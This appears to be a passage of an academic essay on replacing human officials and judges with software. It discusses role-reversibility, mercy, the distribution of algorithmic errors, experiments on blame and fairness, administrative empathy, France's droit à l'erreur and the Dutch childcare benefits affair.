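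Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's answer is role-reversibility, the principle that those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged in the same way. They argue that in a democracy, judge and defendant could always have been in each other's place. A judge should be able to say that citizens imposed these limits on themselves, and that someone else happens to be answering for breaking them this time. A defendant should be able to say that citizens run the process themselves, and that someone else happens to be in charge of it this time. Both would recognise what the two writers call a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic.

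Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility matters in two ways. A judge who could have been the defendant is more likely to take the decision seriously, because she can imagine what it would do to her. Role-reversibility also makes judgment an act of self-government. Without it, citizens would stand outside the process and wait for its verdict. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson therefore hold that role-reversibility is valuable in itself, even if it does not make decisions more accurate.

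Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors leave their jobs for a few days, decide whether a fellow citizen is guilty, and go back to lives in which someone could accuse them too. They respond to the case as human beings and not as officials, and so the legal system has to acknowledge what people suffer because of its judgments. A machine would lose nothing by going to prison, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. Their argument does not depend on jurors knowing right from wrong better than judges do, and a jury may well reach the same verdict as a judge. They also accept that countries did not introduce juries for the sake of role-reversibility.

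Pasquale extends the principle to public agencies. He argues that they owe people a hearing before someone who can understand "on a visceral level" what it means to go to prison or to be in desperate need after losing benefits.

Role-reversibility requires more than the exchange of reasons that Tasioulas values. He sees the jury as a way for people without legal training to take part in that exchange. On his account, a judge must be able to consider reasons and commit herself to a decision, but need not be vulnerable. A wise being that could never be poor, ill or imprisoned might meet his conditions, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to disqualify it.

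Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people lose something even when a machine decides correctly. If a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, the person deserves a decision from somebody who understands what it means for that particular life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks AI cannot bear this weight because it is not vulnerable in the way that gives rise to compassion, and that an official who only reports the machine's output does not bear it either. She confines her argument to high-stakes decisions and wants the public to debate which decisions those are.

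### Can a machine serve the same ends?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. Democracy needs role-reversibility to reach those ends as long as humans judge, but might no longer need it if AI judges could reach them in another way. He concludes more generally that a new technology can separate a form from the purpose it used to serve, so we have to examine each separately.

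Parents sometimes tell the child who cuts a cake to take the last slice. The rule makes her cut fairly, because otherwise she would get the smallest slice. Applying it to a cake-cutting machine would be pointless, since the machine has no appetite to restrain. Being subject to the law restrains a human judge in a similar way. If she were exempt, she might be careless about the law or favour others who were exempt. Software has no self-interest to restrain, although the people who commission it do.

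The reply answers the idea that exposure makes judges careful well, because engineers can test directly whether software treats like cases alike. It is less conclusive about self-government, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value for its own sake. Citizens might still govern themselves if they voted to adopt the software and could vote to remove it, much as with speed cameras. But they would then control only the system in general, whereas a jury lets a few citizens decide a particular case.

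Ebrahimi Afrouzi himself opposes AI judges. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he imagines a monster that can predict every judgment word for word from patterns in earlier texts. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, it can only list the patterns that produced the ruling, which is not even an attempt to justify the payment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that any AI that works by correlation has this defect. His objection concerns the reasons behind a ruling, so it would remain even if someone could make the monster as vulnerable as Tom.

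### Whether mercy can be automated

The journal published a new defence of the principle on the same day as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. They place their argument in a tradition of thinking about criminal justice that runs from the Greek philosopher Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca.

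An argument that software cannot show mercy can start from the idea that mercy is by definition undeserved. Suppose a city programs its software to cancel the first parking fine of any driver with a clean record. Every such driver is then entitled to the cancellation, so it is no longer mercy. Adding conditions would only narrow the entitlement. Cancelling fines at random wouldn't be merciful either, because nobody would have responded to the driver's situation.

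Tasioulas argues that mercy can operate within rules. Sentencing guidelines, for example, can treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency. If he is right, programmers could automate at least part of mercy. Brennan-Marquez seems to have become more cautious. The summary of his February 2026 lecture, UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls mercy "far harder to automate" than justice but does not call it impossible.

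Ms Laine may not need mercy, even if nobody can automate it. Lawyers use "equity" to mean correcting a rule that gives an unjust result in a particular case. When President Obama granted clemency to non-violent drug offenders because "the punishment didn't fit the crime", he was giving them what he thought they deserved. The hardship clause likewise exists because the income limit is sometimes unfair. Ms Laine is asking the city to apply its own rules properly, so the argument about mercy applies more to pardons and criminal sentences than to her rent.

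Mercy also has opponents. *Mercy in Context* lists, among others, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy "a vice", the product of dangerous sentimentality. Dan Markel argued that mercy towards an offender breaks a basic norm of fair dealing. Their criticism is especially strong when mercy comes from fellow feeling, because a judge will probably think "that could have been my son" more readily about some offenders than others.

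### Who is really exposed

A juror could plausibly become a defendant, but it is much less clear that a benefits official could become a claimant. The official has a secure job and a salary above the income limit, and the people who set her targets earn even more. Asylum is the extreme case, because an official who decides claims in her own country will never need to seek asylum there.

Supporters of role-reversibility can reply that anyone might lose a job, fall ill or have to flee. But if a remote possibility is enough, any human official, however comfortable, satisfies the principle, and it does little to help Ms Laine. If officials must have a real chance of changing places with claimants, much of the existing benefits system violates the principle, as the software does. Defenders of unconditional forgiveness face a similar choice and take the stricter version. They hold that people share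 a common nature because they might quite easily have acted as badly as the wrongdoer, not merely because they conceivably could have.

A city could deliberately increase decision-makers' exposure to the software's errors. It could appoint people who have received housing benefit to the panel that hears appeals, or run its fraud model on the expense claims of councillors and senior managers, with the same threshold and the same suspension of payments. Councillors whose own payments had been suspended for six weeks might choose a different threshold. These measures would meet much of the requirement of role-reversibility even though software still scored the claims, because the people responsible for the software would also be subject to its errors.

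Solidarity with someone who has made a mistake is also different from choosing a system that makes more mistakes. Ms Laine may decide to forgive a caseworker who wronged her, but that doesn't entitle the city to keep a less accurate system so that its victims have a person to forgive. The extra victims would lose their rent for the sake of a relationship between citizens and officials that they might not value. MacLachlan argues in *Forgiveness and Moral Solidarity* that people who stand in solidarity with victims can sometimes forgive too. But even if Ms Laine's neighbours may forgive a past wrong to her, they cannot consent to a future one on her behalf. Even if people in experiments tolerate human mistakes more readily, that would not by itself justify making more of them.

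### Errors that fall on the same people

So far, this reasoning favours whichever system makes fewer mistakes, but it becomes less simple when the mistakes affect different people. Suppose a city decides 100,000 benefit cases a year, 4,000 of which concern people with irregular earnings. Officials get 4 per cent of all cases wrong, spread evenly. Software gets 2 per cent of all cases wrong, but all its errors affect people with irregular earnings.

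| | Officials decide all cases | Software decides all cases | Officials decide irregular earnings, software the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 4,000 with irregular earnings | 160 (4%) | 2,000 (50%) | 160 (4%) |
| Errors among the other 96,000 | 3,840 (4%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total errors | 4,000 | 2,000 | 160 |

Robodebt's averaging concentrated its errors on much the same group.

If the city replaces its officials with the software, it spares 3,840 people with regular earnings and wrongs 1,840 more people with irregular ones, or about 2.1 people spared for each additional person wronged. The city should use the software if every error does the same harm, but keep the officials if an error hurts someone with irregular earnings more than about 2.1 times as much as someone with regular earnings. It could easily do so, because people with unpredictable wages often have little saved.

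The difference grows over time. If officials' errors are independent, a person whose case comes up every year has a 34 per cent chance of at least one error in ten years, and only a 6 per cent chance of more than one. If software repeats the same mistake every year, the same 2,000 people will receive a wrong decision all ten times.

Someone who did not know how she earned her living would choose the software, because it would cut her risk of an error from 4 to 2 per cent. But people do know how they earn their living. Under the officials, everyone runs the same risk, and a person who escapes an error can truthfully say that it might have happened to her. The software never fails the 96,000, so they cannot say this and have little reason to vote for repairing it.

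Solidarity therefore counts against leaving the software's errors concentrated on one group. That doesn't mean the city should go back to the officials, because doing so would wrong 3,840 people who could have been spared, and they could fairly object that solidarity doesn't require this. Real officials' errors are also less evenly spread than the example assumes. Like the software, the Dutch officials who gave young women smaller student grants made errors against one group.

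The city can avoid most of the conflict by having officials decide the 4,000 difficult cases and the software decide the rest, which reduces the total to 160 errors (last column of the table). To do this, it has to know which kinds of cases the software gets wrong. The average error rate of 2 per cent does not show this, so the city would have to check a sample of decisions from each group of claimants. If it could not separate the groups in advance, those who gained from the software would at least owe the others quick correction and full compensation, paid from what the city had saved.

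Concentrated errors also weaken the case for finality. Tasioulas accepts that the value of having a human judge can shrink or disappear if decisions systematically depart from the law, and the same should hold for the value of treating a decision as final. The usual practical reason for finality is the cost of reopening cases. Somebody would have to reread all 100,000 files to find the officials' 4,000 scattered errors. Once somebody has noticed the fault in the software, a search for irregular earnings narrows the work to 4,000 files, half of which contain a mistake. Applying the same appeal deadline to both systems would make final the errors that the city could correct most cheaply.

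## Experiments on blame, trust and forgiveness after errors

If the argument from solidarity is right about how people feel, Ms Laine should find a caseworker's mistake easier to live with than the same mistake by software. Researchers test ideas like this by describing a decision to two groups, telling one that a person made it and the other that a machine did, and comparing the reactions. People do not always favour the human decision-maker. Their reactions depend largely on what went wrong and on whom the researchers ask them to judge.

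### Confidence after an error

In 2015 the researchers Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In five studies, participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether to tie their own pay to the algorithm's later forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

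*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included forecasting and estimating numbers from a picture. But these participants knew only where the advice came from, whereas Dietvorst's had seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may well expect a lot from a machine at first and lose confidence quickly once they see it make mistakes.

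Whether people are wrong to avoid an algorithm after it makes a mistake depends on the error. Because software tends to repeat a mistake in similar cases, a tenant with irregular wages has good reason to avoid the city's program after it miscounts them once. Dietvorst's participants had less excuse, because every forecaster is sometimes wrong and some of them had seen that the algorithm's errors were smaller.

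### Accidents and discrimination

For the book *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and four co-authors put more than 80 scenarios to about 6,000 people in the United States. In one scenario, an excavator at a building site unearths a grave. Some participants read that a human operated the excavator and others that it was autonomous. Summarizing the results for City Journal, Hidalgo said that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". They either think a person meant harm or excuse him completely. They see less intention in a machine but do not fully excuse it, so they judge it more harshly than a person for an accident. The difference was especially large when somebody was physically hurt.

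This fits the argument from solidarity, but only for accidents. When the decision was biased, Hidalgo's participants judged humans only slightly more harshly than machines.

Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found, in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring first published in 2022, that people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did, because they were less inclined to attribute the algorithm's decision to prejudice. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable for the same discrimination when an algorithm had made the decision.

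*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a survey experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm had discriminated. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024), by contrast, 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the government less for an administrative error if AI had made the decision or helped to make it. They blamed it more if they learned that the victim was deserving. The two experiments differ in the type of error as well as the country, so they cannot show whether national attitudes explain the contrast.

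### Officials who follow or override the machine

Legal scholars worry that blame will push officials to obey algorithms. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and he commits another crime, critics can point to the score. If the score was low, she can cite it in her defense. Her safest course would then be to follow the algorithm's recommendation every time.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way, using two representative US samples with 2,765 respondents in all. In every version of their story, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. The judge decides either alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison,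 which the judge rejects. Respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

Respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm more than one who had decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale, or about 0.8 of a point. They blamed a judge who had overridden it about 6 per cent more. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

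These effects were small and did not change whether respondents would vote for the judge. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,423 people in March 2022, the differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The algorithm probably neither shielded the judge from blame nor added much to it.

The second experiment also suggested why agreeing with the algorithm protects a judge so little from blame. Many respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on her own judgment. One wrote that "they hold the office". This belief accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame, although the researchers warn that the estimate is not robust. When the judge overrode the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33 per cent more than those with the least.

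The caseworker who approved Ms Laine's refusal in a batch of two hundred could therefore expect little sympathy for saying that the software recommended it. She might deserve more, since she had only seconds to consider the case and a judge has longer. The comparison is also imperfect because a pedestrian's death attracts attention that a wrong refusal of housing benefit seldom does. The American respondents were assessing a particular judge and the Chinese respondents were assessing the government, so using AI might reduce the blame on an authority but not on the official who used it.

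### Losing before a judge and before a machine

People also have to accept unfavourable decisions that are not clearly wrong. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans about a man who loses his case. An arbitrator refuses him a refund for a camera, or a court denies him bail or gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Respondents rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

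In the first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 respondents rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In the second, in March 2021, 5,086 respondents read only the bail story and rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower. In both experiments, a hearing raised the rating by about 0.3 points, and so did a decision that people could trace. Neither raised the human's rating detectably more than the algorithm's, even though John's hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words.

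In the second experiment, a hearing and a traceable decision together raised fairness ratings by 0.58 points, as much as having a human decide. An algorithm that offered both would thus seem about as fair as a human who offered neither. Many benefits offices now do something close to the second, refusing applicants without a hearing or a clear account of how they decided.

The gap between the human and the algorithm was somewhat larger when the decision was a prison sentence than when it was the inspection of a camera lens, but Chen and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance. They also asked what respondents believed about each decision-maker. In the bail story, about 29 per cent of the gap came from a belief that the algorithm was less accurate, 27 per cent from a belief that it considered fewer of the relevant facts, and 12 per cent from a belief that it understood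 John less well. John's sense of having had a say accounted for only 2 per cent. These shares are rough because they depend on strong assumptions about how the beliefs relate to one another. Still, they suggest that much of the objection to robot judges is about the quality of their decisions, which may improve.

A larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether adding a human would remove the gap. In its two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants, some read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. They rated this procedure as fair as a purely human one, even if the human barely looked at the case. The Tinbergen Institute's earlier summary of the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), reports the same finding from a comparison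 of brief and thorough reviews.

Human review closed the gap for White participants and for conservatives, but only narrowed it for Black liberals. Perhaps a human's approval is less reassuring to people who expect human judges to be biased. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. On this evidence, the caseworker with two hundred files would make the city's procedure seem fairer to most people without improving it for Ms Laine.

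### Choosing a system in advance

Citizens may want something different when they choose a system than when they react to one decision. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019 for *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. Respondents repeatedly chose between two AI-based systems for processing work visas or parking permits. The systems differed at random in accuracy, cost, the share of the decision left to an official, and other features. For the parking permits, some respondents read about a policy that gave officials little discretion, while others read about permits for people with particular needs or caring responsibilities, where officials had a lot of discretion.

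The table gives the change in the chance that respondents would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is right in 99% of decisions, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| An official makes 75% of the decision, not none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Nobody can appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| An application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

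Respondents cared far more about accuracy and appeals than about how much of the decision an official made. More human involvement did little to make up for a system's other faults. A city that wants tenants to accept its software would do better to correct the software's errors and offer an appeal than to add a caseworker who approves its output.

The results in the last column don't fit well with the idea that people want an official to judge cases of need. Permits based on need are the closest thing in these experiments to Ms Laine's hardship clause, yet giving officials three-quarters of the decision had no clear effect there. Respondents seemed to prefer that officials make only a quarter of it, though the evidence for this is weak. They may have been thinking of other people's claims to a scarce parking space, and might answer differently if they expected to need the exception themselves.

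In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), a human or an algorithm redistributed money that participants had earned. A majority preferred the algorithm, but participants rated the human's decisions more favourably. People who support automation may therefore still be dissatisfied with the decisions software makes about them.

Information about AI can also change people's answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail. Trust in government rose somewhat when respondents read about the benefits of using AI for routine tasks, but fell below the level for purely human administration when they read about risks. Depending on which risk they read about, between 66 and 71 per cent then wanted less AI in government. General assurances seem to have less effect than concrete benefits or risks. According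 to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a Belgian experiment in 2023 found that telling citizens about ethical AI did little to increase their trust, which depended more on the attitudes they already held.

### Apology and forgiveness

These experiments on public decisions measured blame, trust, fairness and preference, but not forgiveness. A person can blame a caseworker heavily and still forgive her, or trust her again without having had anything to forgive. The experiments closest to forgiveness are about apologies by advisers and chatbots.

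OwnYourAI, a vendor of AI systems, summarises two experiments in which people received advice from an AI or a human expert. They were less forgiving of mistakes by the AI than by the human, and a simple apology from the AI did not restore their confidence in its advice or their reliance on it. Ms Laine would want a caseworker's apology to do something other than restore her confidence, since she might forgive the caseworker and still ask for someone else to handle her file.

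*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examines apologies by chatbots built on language models. People's trust in the chatbot's next answer depended on the type of mistake. After a biased answer, 40 per cent described the mistake as minor. After an invented answer, a fifth said they would trust the chatbot only under certain conditions, and 15 per cent planned to change how they used it. Some people blamed a factual mistake on human error, such as an unclear question. They could all stop using the chatbot or check its answers, whereas a tenant cannot take her benefits claim to another city's office.

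### Bias against machines or a wish for recourse

In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Keane Woods regards much of this behaviour as a harmful bias. He thinks people should judge an algorithm by whether it does a task better than the method it would replace, not by whether it has any flaws. Some patients, for example, prefer a human doctor even when researchers tell them that the doctor is less effective than the machine. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor stopped Uber's tests but announced no comparable change in response to that year's 1,010 deaths in crashes with human drivers on the state's roads.

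The Arizona example is weaker than it looks because Woods compares deaths without accounting for miles driven, and human drivers covered vastly more miles than Uber's cars. He gives rates for Tesla, which reported one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous system on, compared with a national average of one crash for every 492,000 miles. But human drivers were supervising the Teslas, so the comparison does not show how safely the system would drive alone.

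Bonezzi (2022) provides better evidence of a double standard. People demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, which he attributes to people's illusion that they understand how humans decide. Judges and recruiters are often as opaque as algorithms. If Ms Laine trusts a caseworker only because she imagines she can follow the caseworker's thinking, she is making a mistake that better information might correct.

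Other researchers see a reasonable concern behind the dislike of machines. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the United States. Participants thought that AI did mechanical tasks well but applied rigid criteria and could not handle morally complicated cases. They valued what the researchers call "negotiability", the possibility of going beyond the formal criteria and working flexibly around the system. Ms Laine needed this when her form had no hardship box. Horvath's respondents, too, cared much more about being able to appeal than about how much of the decision an official made.

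The existing experiments do not settle the dispute. In the 2026 fairness study, a quick glance from a judge was enough to reassure participants, although a thorough review should reassure them more if people mainly want someone who can correct mistakes. Perhaps participants assumed that even a hurried judge would step in if something looked wrong. Respondents in the John Smith stories doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the text described it as very accurate. That could be prejudice, or a sensible reluctance to believe an authority's description of its own software.

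A better experiment would separate the effect of having a human decide from the effect of being able to correct mistakes. Researchers could pay participants for a task and then wrongly withhold the money from some of them. In one group, a person makes the decision and nobody can change it. In another, software makes it and an appeal reliably reverses wrong refusals within a day. Participants would know that the person and the software make equally many mistakes before any appeal, and that neither tends to repeat its mistakes on the same people. They would then choose which one should decide their next payment.

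If most chose the person, that would support Woods's explanation, because they would be giving up a real remedy to avoid a machine. If most chose the software, the wish for recourse would explain more. Researchers could also raise the price of a human decision to see how much participants would pay. Even a high price would not prove a bias, because participants would be paying for something worthwhile if Tasioulas is right about the value of facing someone who stands behind the decision.

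### From reactions to policy

Most respondents in these experiments read an invented story about somebody else and had nothing at stake, whereas Ms Laine could lose her home. Although anger can fade within minutes in a survey, she might stay angry for years, or she might not care who made the mistake as long as the city paid the arrears.

Many respondents also read carelessly. Horvath and colleagues included three attention checks, and only 479 of their 2,143 respondents passed all of them. Selecting respondents more strictly on these checks made the results less precise but did not change the general pattern. In the John Smith experiments, roughly a fifth of respondents could not correctly recall whether he had received a hearing. Such inattention probably makes real differences look smaller than they are.

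Several of the main studies also predate the release of ChatGPT. Horvath collected answers in 2019, the John Smith experiments ran in 2020 and 2021, and Ozer's second survey took place in March 2022. Respondents had to imagine an algorithm that could listen to a defendant, but many people have since talked to a chatbot. Familiarity could make them more tolerant, or more aware that a machine's wrong answers can sound confident.

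AI may also change how people see officials. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Thinking about AI made respondents pay closer attention to the failings of human decision-makers. They worried less about discrimination by AI when they had first considered that human recruiters might discriminate. Since software may change how far people tolerate officials' mistakes, that tolerance is not a fixed standard for software to meet.

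A government could not determine which mistakes are acceptable from measurements alone, even perfect ones. If citizens blame the authorities less when AI is involved, as the Chinese respondents did, a ministry could escape criticism by automating the decisions it handles worst, but it would owe its victims just as much as before. Unpopularity alone would not justify giving up better software, but a city could not simply ignore complaints either. Tenants who distrust the software may stop applying for benefits they are entitled to, and they would not be included in any error rate.

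## Empathy towards the people whom decisions affect

Tenants who complain that software treated them coldly may mean that it had no information about their lives, that nobody cared, or that nobody did anything to help. Administrative empathy is an authority's capacity to understand a person's situation and to let that understanding affect how it treats them.

*Empathy as a Public Value* (Beck and Ranchordas, 2024) distinguishes rational, emotional and behavioural empathy. An official shows rational empathy if she works out how spending 300 euros a month on medicine affects a household with 1,560. She shows emotional empathy if she feels some of Ms Laine's worry, and behavioural empathy if she phones to explain the hardship clause. An official can show one kind without another. One may feel dreadful about Ms Laine and still refuse her, while another may dislike her but pay because he has understood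 the bills.

Beck and Ranchordas care most about how officials behave and do not ask them to feel sorry for anyone. They think empathy mainly improves people's experience of dealing with an authority and may leave the decision unchanged. For example, the Dutch research funder NWO for years emailed applicants that if their number was not on the list of winners, they had not been selected. A sentence acknowledging their effort would have been easy to add. This is a fair point about people who lose for good reason, but a kinder letter would not help Ms Laine pay her rent.

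A fair decision also needs different things at different stages of the case. The person who designs the application form must understand how different applicants live, but she cannot feel with thousands of people she will never meet. At a hearing, the official must understand the applicant and show it, because people who think nobody is listening stop explaining. The person who decides the case must understand every legally relevant fact. After a mistake, the authority mainly has to act to correct it. Feeling with applicants may make an official more patient or curious at any of these stages, but a fair result doesn't seem to depend on it at any of them.

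### Before the decision and after it

In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, Ranchordás (2022) argues that authorities have a duty to learn how their procedures look to the people who use them, above all to those who are ill, poor or unable to cope with online services. Before they make any decision, this duty requires them to ask whether to automate at all, write in plain language, and keep a telephone line and an offline route open.

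Michigan's unemployment agency did little to consider how its decisions would affect people when it introduced MiDAS, a fraud detection system that produced about 34,000 false accusations. The agency sent notices to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Many learned of the accusation only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency left more than 90 per cent of calls to its help line unanswered. Anyone who had imagined being a former claimant could have foreseen most of these problems.

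Good design can help people who never meet an official. Estonian law forbids public bodies from asking for information the state already stores, and parents of a newborn receive an offer of benefits they only have to confirm. The designers built their understanding of new parents into the software. In Bangladesh, senior civil servants gain such understanding by posing as ordinary users of services outside their own ministry, without the privileges of their rank.

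Ranchordás wants authorities, after making a decision, to forgive some of the mistakes that citizens make in good faith. An authority might accept a late appeal, allow more time for evidence or hold another hearing. It might also take on the burden of proving anything its software flags. In 2011 the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with a mentally ill veteran of the Korean War who had missed a 120-day deadline by 15 days. The Court thought a rigid deadline would conflict with the law on veterans' benefits, which gives the veteran the benefit of any doubt.

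Ranchordás does not want exceptions to become routine, so she limits forgiveness to exceptional circumstances that officials assess case by case. This leaves a caseworker unsure how ill or poor someone must be to qualify, whereas France has a more precise rule.

### France's right to make a mistake

A French law of 10 August 2018 created a *droit à l'erreur*, a right to make a mistake. A circular from the national pension fund (Cnav), *Instauration d'un droit à l'erreur porté par la loi Essoc* (2019), sets out the text. If someone breaks a rule for the first time, or makes a factual mistake in describing their situation, and corrects it unprompted or when asked, the authority may not punish them with a fine or the loss of a benefit they are otherwise due.

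The right does not protect anyone who committed fraud or acted in bad faith, which the law defines as deliberately disregarding a rule. In a dispute, the authority has to prove the fraud or bad faith. The law also makes exceptions for penalties that European law requires, rules that directly protect health, safety or the environment, penalties in contracts, and sanctions that regulators impose on the professionals they supervise.

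Suppose a pensioner forgets to report some rent he receives, and the fund pays him 50 euros too much each month for 12 months. When it finds out, it gives him two months to correct his declaration. If he does, he pays no penalty, but he must still return the 600 euros. Cnav explains that repayment is not a punishment, because he was never entitled to the money. If the mistake had led the fund to pay him too little, it would owe him the arrears.

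Officials still have to interpret the right. A government working group proposed counting first mistakes separately for each type of error, so that someone who made a mistake about income would still be protected for a later first mistake about residence. Cnav chose a stricter reading, reasoning that it sends people all the rules that apply to them after their first mistake. But it was generous about lateness. The government had meant to exclude missed deadlines, but Cnav noted that no text set pensioners a deadline for reporting a change in their circumstances.

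According to a progress sheet from modernisation.gouv.fr, tax and social security bodies have applied the right to make mistakes in more than 455,588 cases since 2019, 58 per cent of them in family benefit offices. The figure does not show how many people officials punished who should have benefited from the right. Mistakes are common. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, heard that uncorrected errors in family benefits paid in 2024 came to 6.8 billion euros, or 8.5 per cent of the total. This sum includes both underpayments and overpayments, and the family benefit fund itself made some of the errors.

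The right to make an honest mistake is weakest where mistakes are hard to tell from fraud. According to *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the national rights watchdog, offices sometimes blurred the line by using categories between error and fraud. Claimants still have trouble relying on the right once an office alleges fraud. The label matters because a finding of fraud allows the office to impose penalties, reclaim money from more than two years back and refuse to cancel the debt. Rapporteurs in the Assemblée nationale have also called for a clearer distinction between error and fraud.

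A program can check whether this is the pensioner's first mistake and whether he corrected it in time. Whether he meant to deceive the fund depends on what he knew and how he understood the form, so somebody has to ask him and consider his answer. But nobody has to sympathize with him, because he has a right, subject to conditions, and does not depend on an official's mercy.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

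From 2005, Dutch parents could claim an allowance for part of the cost of childcare, and they paid the rest themselves. The Tax Administration paid in advance and checked later. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, it reclaimed the entire allowance for the year.

Suppose childcare costs a mother 10,000 euros a year and the allowance covers 80 per cent, or 8,000 euros, but she can prove payments of only 9,500 euros. A proportionate rule would give her 7,600 euros (80 per cent of 9,500), so she would repay 400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay all 8,000. If she had the same shortfall in each of four years, she would owe 32,000 euros instead of 1,600.

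The Tax Administration used a risk model to choose which applications its officials would check. Ranchordás reports that the model took applicants' nationality into account from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. The administration also pursued whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used, and it did not need a model to do this.

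For several years from 2012, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes because of a simple administrative error. More than half of the families had immigrant backgrounds. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, divorced or lost their homes, and some lost custody of their children.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte, who also led the next government, acknowledged that the state had treated innocent people as criminals and ruined their lives.

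By then the state had promised every wronged parent at least 30,000 euros. Ranchordás (2022) put the number of affected families at more than 20,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims, so the flat payment alone comes to about 1.2 billion euros. The state also cancelled debts and paid the children between 2,000 and 10,000 euros each, depending on age. Parents who lost more than 30,000 euros can claim the difference, but many have waited years for an assessment.

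In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, often described as a scandal about an algorithm, the model only chose which files to review. Politicians wrote a strict law, officials sent out the repayment demands, and judges upheld them. The parliamentary committee concluded that the administrative courts had for years helped sustain a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what the law prescribed. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held until October 2019 that the statute required full repayment, then decided that the same statute allowed proportionate repayment. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a government legal adviser, wrote in a memo that the administration had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

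Nearly all these officials and judges were presumably able to empathize with a mother who had lost her home. But the officials had targets to meet and saw files more often than parents, and many of them believed the law gave them no choice. Their capacity for empathy did little to help the parents as long as the rule left no way to act on it. A program would have kept requiring full repayment until somebody rewrote it. The judges did eventually change their reading of the law, but by then some of the wrongly accused parents had waited about seven years.

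### Deciding and listening

In *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (2025), Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, argues that discretionary decisions need human empathy. He starts from the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He takes this to mean that an official with discretion must weigh everything relevant with due care and look for the best decision, rather than simply pick any lawful outcome.

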